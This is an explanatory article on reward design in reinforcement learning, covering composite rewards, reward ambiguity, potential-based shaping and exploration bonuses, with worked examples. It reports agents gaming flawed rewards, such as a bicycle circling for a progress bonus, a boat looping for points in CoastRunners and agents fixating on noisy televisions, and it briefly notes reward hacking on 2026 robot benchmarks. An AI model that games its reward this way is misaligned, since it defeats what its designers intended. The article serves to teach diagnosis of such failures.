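# Why Hand-Tuned Bonuses and Penalties Make Reinforcement Learning Agents Hard to Diagnose

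## What a composite reward is and why it is hard to read from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a board game, a simulated spacecraft, or a robot's own legs and the floor under them. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes the interaction as a loop in which the agent observes the current state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Each reward is a single number, which can be negative.

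The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counted less. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less, because it multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the tenth step counts for 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.87. With γ at 0.99, it counts for about 9.14. The discount factor is formally part of the task, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people typically choose it to make learning workable, so it is another setting for the designer to tune.

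Many agents choose actions by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return expected from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q-value. But the agent has to estimate Q-values from its own experience, so its estimates are unreliable for states it has never visited.

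### Why designers add terms

The most direct reward gives the agent 1 when it completes the task and 0 at all other times. Designers rarely use it because, as Booth and colleagues explain, it is often too sparse to learn from. An agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed, and if every reward is 0, it has no basis for preferring one action to another. In the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto break this rule in the same book by replacing the reward r in one algorithm with r + κ√τ, where τ is a number of time steps and κ is a constant that the designer picks. The extra term is an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it has seldom met.

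Another kind of extra term is a shaping reward, which guides learning towards the task but isn't a goal in itself, such as a small reward for each metre of progress. A step penalty subtracts from the reward on every step, whatever the agent does, to make it finish sooner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the designer's dilemma as a choice between a reward that is easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer intended, and one that is well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Most real rewards are a compromise between the two, made by adding terms together.

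The result is a composite reward, a weighted sum of several terms:

R = w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + wₘ·Rₘ

Each R is a reward component and each w is a weight, which the designer usually sets by hand. The notation and the name follow *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022). One of the paper's test cases is Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent must land a spacecraft on a pad using as little fuel as possible. The reward has one term for landing, one for crashing, two for engine use, and five shaping rewards for staying upright, moving towards the pad, moving slowly, touching down with the left leg and touching down with the right. At each step, the agent receives these terms combined into a single number.

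Rewards for walking robots have more terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, report that rewards for humanoid robots often have more than twenty terms, which makes tuning hard and training brittle. Their own reward has fewer than ten, but it includes penalties whose weights grow during training, so the agent maximises a different sum late in a run than at the start. *HLO-AMP* (2026), on legged robots that also handle objects, lists eleven weighted terms. Eight are penalties on things like joint torque, foot slip and hard contact, and a ninth penalises the gap between what the robot's high-level controller commands and what the low-level one delivers. The task itself has a weight of +10, and an "alive bonus" has a weight of +5. The bonus is a constant reward on every step, meant to discourage the robot from ending the episode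 (one run of the task) early.

### Reward ambiguity

When a composite reward produces bad behaviour, the designer wants to know which term is responsible. This is hard to determine because of reward ambiguity, which means that different contributions from the components can explain the same behaviour or the same total reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem an early formal treatment and called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of rewards. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Excluding zero doesn't help much, because any reward that fits the behaviour still fits after being divided by a million.

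In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards share the same optimal policies. To construct such a reward, we can choose any number as the value of each state in which the agent can still act. We then set the reward for each optimal action so that the reward plus the discounted value of what follows equals the value of the current state. For every other action, we can choose any reward that makes this sum smaller than the state's value. The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one but may have nothing else in common with it. No amount of behaviour observed in that one environment can distinguish the two.

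Knowing an agent's returns as well as its behaviour narrows the set of possible reward functions, but Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact return of every possible complete episode does not determine which one is in use. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent sometimes passes through a doorway that it must leave on the next step. We
 add a bonus of 0.9 for entering the doorway and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and it cancels the bonus. Every episode has the same return as before, even though the reward function now includes a bonus for entering the doorway.

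Skalse and colleagues note that for many purposes this ambiguity doesn't matter. If all the compatible rewards lead to the same policy, and the policy is all one wants, any of them will do. In diagnosis, a designer knows the reward formula she wrote, but she can't see the value estimates that the agent has built from its experience and acts on. An agent that has never encountered one component of the reward behaves just like an agent whose reward lacks that component. Each candidate diagnosis therefore corresponds to some reward under which the bad behaviour would be optimal, and the theorems show that there are many such rewards. The designer also uses a diagnosis to decide what to change, and two rewards that produce the same behaviour now can lead to quite different behaviour after the same change.

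The other form of ambiguity comes from adding the rewards together. If a language model earns one point for a correct answer and one for the right format, a designer who sees only a total of 1 can't tell which it earned. Some training methods also lose this kind of information from the learning signal. GRPO, a common one, compares several answers to the same prompt and converts each total into an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average divided by the group's spread. With two answers and two yes-or-no criteria, the totals are 0 and 1 if the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one. If the second meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. Both cases convert to advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so the second answer gets no extra credit for meeting both criteria. *GDPO* (2026) documents this collapse and avoids it by normalising each reward separately before adding,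 which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

### A goal, a pit and a charge for every step

A world small enough to solve on paper shows how this plays out. The discount factor is 0.9. A goal worth +10 is ten steps away and a pit worth −3 is one step away. Both end the episode. Every step costs 0.5, and standing still counts as a step. The composite reward therefore has three components, for the goal, the pit and the step penalty. An agent at the start has three plans worth comparing:

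- Stand still forever. The penalties add up to −0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5.
- Jump into the pit. One step penalty and the pit make −0.5 − 3 = −3.5.
- Walk to the goal. Ten discounted step penalties come to −0.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9), about −3.26. The goal adds 3.87, for a return of about +0.62.

Walking to the goal earns the highest return, as the designer intended, but the agent has to reach the goal before the +10 can affect its estimates. If each of the ten steps requires one particular move out of four, ten random moves reach the goal about once in a million attempts, while one random move in four lands in the pit. An agent that has never found the goal loses the same half point per step whether it wanders or stands still, and the best return it has seen is the −3.5 for jumping, so it jumps. Jumping straight away gives it only one step of experience per episode,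 which leaves it little chance to discover the goal.

A designer who watches this will probably suspect the step penalty, and the algebra seems to support her suspicion. With a penalty of c per step, waiting is worth −c / (1 − 0.9) and jumping is worth −c − 3, so jumping beats waiting whenever c exceeds 3 × (1 − 0.9) / 0.9, or about 0.33. She cuts the penalty to 0.2. Waiting is now worth −2 and jumping −3.2, so the agent stops jumping into the pit and stands still instead.

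The agent was reckless and is now idle, but both behaviours are symptoms of the same fault, which is that it has never found the goal. Because idleness looks like a different problem, the designer would naturally add an inaction penalty, which applies only on steps when the agent does nothing. An extra penalty of 0.3 for standing still would produce a third symptom, pacing back and forth, because pacing still incurs a penalty of 0.2 a step and gives the same total of −2.

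The table compares the two penalties discussed so far with a third, harsher one. A well-known textbook grid world shows similar switches in behaviour at several penalty values.

| Step penalty | Stand still | Jump into the pit | Walk to the goal | Agent that has never found the goal | Agent with accurate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | −3.2 | +2.57 | stands still | walks |
| 0.5 | −5 | −3.5 | +0.62 | jumps | walks |
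| 1.3 | −13 | −4.3 | −4.59 | jumps | jumps |

In the bottom row, the reward is at fault. The penalties for ten steps, at 1.3 each, outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, so even an agent with nothing left to learn will jump. A recording of that agent would be identical to one of the agent in the row above, which still has more to learn.

Someone who sees only the jump has at least four explanations to choose from, and can make a respectable case for each.

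**The penalty is too large.** Cutting it below 0.33 does stop the jumping.

**The pit penalty is too small.** With the step penalty left at 0.5, lowering the pit reward below −4.5 also stops the jumping, and the agent again stands still.

A steep discount does not seem to explain why the agent jumps into the pit, even though it reduces a goal worth 10 to 3.87 in the agent's present estimate. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the problem worse for an agent that hasn't found the goal, because waiting forever then has a return of −50 and the pit is much better by comparison. Lowering γ below about 0.86 stops the jumping, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the agent were too short-sighted.

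The agent explores too little. If it reached the goal often enough to learn the value of the route, it would walk there, and the designer would not need to change the reward.

At a penalty of 0.5, changing the penalty, the pit or the discount factor can stop the jumping, but none of these changes gets the agent to the goal. If the designer had judged her repairs by whether the jumping stopped, she would have confirmed a wrong diagnosis up to three times. The results are reversed at a penalty of 1.3, where more exploration does not help, but a penalty of 1.2, a pit at −4 or a discount factor of 0.99 would each make walking the best plan.

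The alive bonus in *HLO-AMP* now makes sense as a counterweight to penalties that add up over time. Such penalties can make ending the episode early the highest-reward option, and a bonus for every step removes that incentive. In the pit world, an alive bonus of 0.3 per step combined with a step penalty of 0.5 gives exactly the same reward as a penalty of 0.2 with no bonus. The agent stands still in both cases, and neither its behaviour nor its total reward can show whether a designer wrote one term or two.

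### Wrong reward, failed learning, or interacting components

It helps to split "why does the agent do that?" into questions that call for different evidence.

The reward is at fault if an agent with accurate value estimates would still misbehave, and better training will then only make the bad behaviour more reliable. In the pit world, one line of arithmetic shows whether such an agent would misbehave. For a humanoid robot whose reward has twenty terms, nobody can compute the optimal policy, so the designer has to guess at it from agents that may have learned badly.

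MacGlashan and colleagues list common reasons why learning fails. The agent's inputs may leave out something it needs for accurate predictions, or it may explore too little. Values may fail to spread back from distant rewards to the states that lead there. The neural network may be too small, or the test environment may differ subtly from the training one. Imbalance between the objectives in the reward is one of the half-dozen causes they list.

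It is hard, in principle as well as in practice, to tell from behaviour alone whether the reward is wrong or the agent failed to learn. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that inferring a reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the two are linked, for example that the agent acts optimally apart from some noise. They cite impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for an observer who tries to learn both the reward and the link from one stream of behaviour. Choosing the simplest joint explanation can't rule out degenerate answers. A designer has an easier problem because she knows the reward formula and only has to work out how the agent's behaviour relates to it. She still can't assume that the agent acts optimally, because that is what is in doubt.

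The two kinds of fault also make each other worse. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a badly specified reward can lead both to unwanted behaviour and to inefficient learning. The step penalty of 0.5, for example, ranks the three plans correctly, but it makes the pit attractive, which cuts short episodes in which the agent might have found the goal.

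Even when each term is sensible and the learning algorithm is sound, the terms can interact badly, because a term's weight in the code doesn't by itself determine how strongly it influences the agent. The simplest reason is that terms can have different scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains language models on two signals that need no human labels. One comes from a vote among clusters of the model's own answers and ranges from 0 to 1. The other measures the model's certainty, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the experimenters added the two before normalising, certainty dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten, and the vote had almost no effect.

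Putting every component on the same scale removes that problem, but equal weights can still give components unequal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that rewards which tend to rise and fall together strengthen each other's association with the total. For example, suppose three normalised rewards each have a weight of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The covariance of each reward with the sum, which measures how closely the total follows it, is 1.8 for the first two and 1.0 for the third, so the third has a little over half the influence of each of the others.

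## Bonuses for progress: the circling bicycle and the looping boat

When an agent never finds a distant goal, a common fix is to reward it for getting closer. The agent gets its first useful reward sooner, but it may find a way to keep collecting these rewards without reaching the goal.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function." Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021) quote this passage in *Policy invariant explicit shaping* as a warning about shaping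 rewards that look reasonable.

The bicycle approaches the goal on one half of each circle and moves away on the other half. Suppose the circle has a radius of 30 metres, the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer but loses none for moving away. Each lap then earns about 60 points and returns the bicycle to where it started. After 17 laps the agent has earned about 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding to the goal.

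This explains how circling earns reward, but it doesn't yet make circling the best plan. A lap is 188 metres long and earns 60 points, or about a third of a point per metre ridden. Riding straight to the goal earns a full point per metre until the agent arrives. Circling only wins if the agent cares enough about what happens after that. If it covers one metre per step, and we leave out any reward for arriving, the returns are roughly:

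| Discount factor | Ride straight to the goal | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 632 | 318 |
| 0.9999 | 952 | 3,183 |

With a discount factor of 0.9999, the reward function causes the circling, because even an agent with accurate Q-values would circle. With 0.999, an agent that circles has failed to learn, because going straight would earn it twice as much reward. The agent's path would look the same in both cases. Behboudian and colleagues describe the loop as the behaviour the agent found optimal, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm claim only that the reward function rewarded it. A penalty for each metre lost, equal to the bonus for each metre gained, would remove the gain from circling with either discount factor. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually trained an agent to balance and reach the goal.

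### The boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

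The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The human players may have been trying to win the race, so beating their score doesn't prove much. More usefully, the same post reports that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally. Even an agent that had mastered the game would therefore skip the race to maximize its score. This makes the boat a clearer case of a faulty reward than the bicycle, and more training would not have fixed it.

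Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to convey the goal of finishing, which the score left out. The agent could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish, or people could rate its episodes. It could also learn from many racing games that finishing is usually the point, though the two warned that such lessons can transfer badly to new settings. An agent that had seen only small penalties for leaving the road might treat it as minor even where the stakes are much higher.

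### Potential-based shaping

Both agents earned reward on the way round a loop and lost nothing on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a shaping reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a map. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives an extra reward of

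F(s, s') = γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is just the change in height. In a chain of states whose potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, for example, each step forward earns 3 and each step back costs 3. For a loop through three states, the extra rewards are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero however long the loop is. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, the agent earns 60 points on one side of a lap and loses 60 on the other. For the boat, the potential could be the number of targets currently knocked down. The agent would gain a point for each target it hit and lose the point when the target reappeared, so it would earn nothing by circling in the lagoon.

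With discounting, the extra rewards over N steps from state s₀ to state s_N add up to

γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. It follows that any policy that is optimal with the potential-based reward is also optimal without it, which is the theorem of Ng and colleagues.

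*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) stresses that γ in the formula must be the discount factor the agent uses in its updates. The potential must also depend only on the state. Behboudian and colleagues note that if it depends on the action too, the agent has to add the potential back to its Q-values before comparing actions.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues' recipe for building many rewards with the same optimal policies is consistent with this, because it uses the details of one particular environment. Their result about returns, however, does involve potentials. The doorway with a bonus of 0.9 for entering and a penalty of 1 for leaving is potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere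 else.

Discounting also makes the reward log harder to read, because a single loop no longer has to sum to zero. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the bicycle is 1,000 metres from the goal, so its potential is −1,000. If it stands still, it receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000, or +10, on every step. Riding a metre towards the goal earns 10.99, and riding a metre away earns 9.01. The +10 gives the agent no reason to prefer standing still, because every plan, including standing still forever, earns the same discounted total of 1,000. But a designer who saw the step-by-step rewards might reasonably think she had found a bug.

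### Limits of the guarantee

By the theorem, a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the task reward, even if that reward is mistaken. In CoastRunners, the task reward was the points for hitting targets. If OpenAI had added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would have remained just as good a plan. The potential that counts knocked-down targets would help only after someone had replaced the original points with a reward for finishing.

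The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a real agent may never reach. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this limit precise by comparing two agents that each keep a table of Q-values. One agent receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimate for every action in state s. After each step, an agent adjusts its estimate in proportion to an error. If the action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s', the first agent's error is

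r + γ·Φ(s') − Φ(s) + γ·max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)

where "max" picks out the best action in s'. The second agent's error is

r + γ·max [Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression with the terms in a different order. If both agents have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts, and the gap between them stays at Φ(s) for every action in s. Most agents choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, so the gap doesn't affect their behavior.

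A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a bad guess can slow the agent down. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose estimates start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach a goal for the first time. In deterministic environments, optimistic initial estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

Even a perfect guess doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal value of each state as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The correct Q-value is then 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. An agent that starts with every estimate at 0 learns nothing when it tries the best action, because that estimate is already right. It has to try the other actions and lower their estimates one by one. If the estimates start slightly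 below 0, the best action stands out the first time the agent tries it.

Wiewiora's proof covers Q-values stored in tables, and he left open whether shaping has further benefits when an agent must generalise across a continuous range of states. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict. It also cites proofs that some forms of shaping speed up learning in agents that learn a model of their environment.

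Attempts to make shaping more convenient can lose the guarantee. Advice such as "go right or down" is often hard to express as a potential, so Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns a potential from the advice during training. They claimed that it would leave the optimal policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues showed, by proof and by experiment, that the method can change the optimal policy. When they corrected it, good advice no longer made learning faster. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged, biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training, and gradually reduces the bias to zero.

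### When an episode ends

The leftover term γᴺ·Φ(s_N) vanishes only if the episode goes on forever. If the episode ends after N steps, the term stays in the agent's return, and its size depends on where and when the agent stopped.

The pit world shows how this can go wrong. The discount factor is 0.9 and the step penalty is 0.5. Suppose the pit lies directly between the start and the goal, and the ten-step route goes around it. The designer sets each potential to 10 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, which gives 8 at the start, 9 at the pit and 10 at the goal. The three plans now have these returns:

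- Jump into the pit: −3.5 + 0.9 × 9 − 8 = −3.4.
- Walk to the goal: 0.62 + 0.9¹⁰ × 10 − 8, or about −3.9.
- Stand still forever: −5 − 8 = −13.

Jumping is now the best plan, even for an agent with accurate Q-values. The pit's potential is slightly lower than the goal's, but the agent collects it nine steps sooner. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at both endings, jumping is worth −11.5 and walking about −7.4, so walking is best again. A time limit can cause the same problem if the learning algorithm treats the cut-off as a real ending, because the agent then gains from being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

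### If there had been ten terms

People could diagnose the problems with the bicycle and the boat because the behaviour was absurd and a single bonus clearly explained it. The boat, for example, was on fire and going in circles, so it was obviously not racing well.

Suppose the bicycle's reward has ten terms, including bonuses for speed, progress, staying upright and smooth steering. A steady circle can earn the full speed and steering bonuses and about a third of the progress bonus. The designer suspects the progress bonus, removes it and trains the agent again. It still circles, because circling earns the speed bonus. She puts the progress bonus back and removes the speed bonus, and the agent still circles, because circling earns part of the progress bonus. In an ablation that removes one term at a time, she would wrongly rule out both terms, although either is enough to cause the circling.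 Testing every pair would take another 45 training runs, and more if she repeats each one to rule out luck.

The designer might not notice the problem. An agent with ten reward terms could settle on a wide arc towards the goal, which looks like a slightly clumsy route but earns extra reward all the way.

Terms can overlap even when a reward has only two of them. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, adds a reward for driving forward to a reward for facing the commanded direction. It notes that the sum works like a logical "or", because the robot can earn either reward without the other. The tutorial then multiplies the two terms, so that driving forward earns nothing when the alignment term is zero. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a robot facing the wrong way can also earn reward by driving backwards.

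Potential-based shaping would leave fewer reward terms to check when an agent misbehaves. If a term has the right form and the designer has handled episode endings correctly, that term can't be why the optimal policy misbehaves, though it may still have affected learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, presents this separation between the optimal policy and the learning process as a main attraction of the method. It also reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee. In those applications, any shaping term could be why the optimal policy misbehaves.

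The bicycle and boat examples are old, and reports of agents circling for a progress bonus are hard to find in 2025 and 2026. This may partly be because engineers who see such an obvious loop fix it without writing a paper about it. Reward hacking continues in other forms, including on robot benchmarks in 2026. A bonus for novelty can also keep an agent from its task, much as the progress bonus did with the bicycle.

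## Exploration bonuses: agents that seek novelty instead of the task

A designer can reward progress towards a goal only if she knows where the goal is. When she doesn't, she can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, in the hope that it comes across the goal along the way. Researchers often call this exploration bonus an intrinsic reward. The agent receives it on top of the task reward:

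total reward = r + β·b

Here r is the task reward, b is the bonus and β is a weight that the designer chooses. If β is too small, the agent may never find a distant goal. If β is too large, the agent may keep looking for new things instead of collecting the task reward. The best weight also depends on how the designer measures novelty. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tuned four bonuses on the same video game and found that the best weights ranged from 0.00005 to 0.1.

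### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest bonus is β/√N(s), where β is a weight and N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s. If β is 1, the agent receives a bonus of 1 on its first visit to a state, 0.1 on its hundredth and 0.01 on its ten-thousandth.

Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because almost no image repeats exactly and nearly every count stays at 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2016 paper, replaced counts with pseudo-counts. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of seeing a given image, then trains on that image once more and gives a new, slightly higher estimate ρ′. If the model worked by plain counting, with n images seen in total, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

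N = ρ·(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if seeing an image once more raises its estimated probability from 0.01 to 0.010989, its pseudo-count is 10. An image the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it resembles familiar ones.

Another type of bonus uses prediction error. A neural network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and what happens. As the agent gains experience of similar situations, the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) found that predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment where methods were compared. Predicting a compressed description of the image worked better, even when a network with random weights produced the description.

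Random network distillation, or RND, also uses a random network but does not predict the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it. The method has three steps:

1. Create a target network f with random weights, and never train it.
2. Train a second network, the predictor f̂, to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent collects.
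3. For each new observation x, use the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² as the bonus.

The target's output is meaningless, but the predictor learns to match it on observations similar to its training data. A large error therefore suggests that the observation is new. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that other digit fell as the number of them in the training data rose.

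### The noisy television

A bonus based on prediction error can be high for reasons other than novelty. The RND paper lists four causes of error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing being predicted, a network that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find a good fit. Only the first is novelty, but the agent earns the same bonus for all four. A single reward component can therefore be ambiguous, much as a sum of components can.

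Randomness causes the best-known failure. Suppose a network has to predict a fair coin toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. A bonus based on that error never shrinks, no matter how many tosses the agent sees. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a television showing random static would keep the agent watching for the same reason.

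Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their experiments on games, so in the curiosity study they built a simulated maze to test it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. With the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

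One of the bonuses in that test had some protection against noise. It used image features from a network trained to guess which action the agent took between two observations. These features should leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as static on a screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2021 paper, points out that this protection fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent's own action then causes the unpredictable change.

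The problem also turned up in an ordinary video game, Montezuma's Revenge. In the RND experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, and an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Burda and colleagues explain that when the agent stood near the boundary, the repeated actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. The game had no television, so a designer would have had to know about the repeated actions to recognise the cause.

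RND was meant to avoid the problem, because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. But *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that when RND receives the television's pixels as input, each visit produces a new random picture. The predictor therefore keeps receiving unfamiliar inputs, and the agent keeps earning a bonus.

An older idea is to reward the agent for improvements in its predictions, since no agent can get better at predicting static. Improvement is hard to estimate, though. In one test in *Curiosity-Critic*, agents rewarded for improvement ended with a mean prediction error of 2.94, higher than the 2.35 for agents that explored at random. The method estimated improvement from one sample at a time, and noise in those samples produced false signs of progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes another way to measure learning progress and calls robust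 exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), about agents built on language models, still lists the problem as a well-known difficulty.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that acts at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. For years, most agents scored close to zero.

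Burda and colleagues tested RND on this game and five others with sparse rewards, and compared it with the same learning algorithm without a bonus and with a prediction-error bonus. The mean scores at the end of training were:

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
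| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run in a longer experiment visited all 24. The prediction-error agent, which got stuck between two rooms, scored lower than the agent with no bonus. RND made a large difference in three of the six games and little or none in the others.

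Once an RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and the agent keeps earning a bonus for them.

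The same bonus was too weak elsewhere in the level. To finish, the agent has to open two final doors, but there are only four keys for six doors, and each key works once. So the agent must leave two of the easier doors shut, even though opening them earns points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent rarely found this strategy. A larger β might have helped with the keys, but it would also have made the skulls more attractive.

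### Results on other games

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration bonuses, and researchers often tuned their methods on it. Ali Taïga and colleagues asked whether the gains carried over to other games. They tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it rates highest but occasionally takes a random one.

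RND and two versions of the pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far more than ε-greedy. On the other six sparse-reward games, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and ε-greedy did clearly better on Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others.

The team then tested two obvious explanations. They retuned two of the bonuses on five different games, in case the original weights suited only Montezuma's Revenge. They also trained agents for a billion frames instead of 200 million. Neither changed the overall result.

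They suspected that Rainbow might make a bonus less useful. It stores past experience and replays important moments many times, so the agent can learn from a rare success without repeating it. But *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result with PPO, which has no such store. Across 61 Atari games, an agent trained with the RND bonus had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the task reward alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) also found that bonuses often helped on the hardest games but greatly reduced performance on the rest.

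*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models*, a 2015 paper, reports that a prediction-error bonus lowered the score on Q\*bert. The game's appearance changes dramatically between levels, and the predictor adapted too slowly, so the agent earned nearly the same bonus in almost every state, whether or not the state was new.

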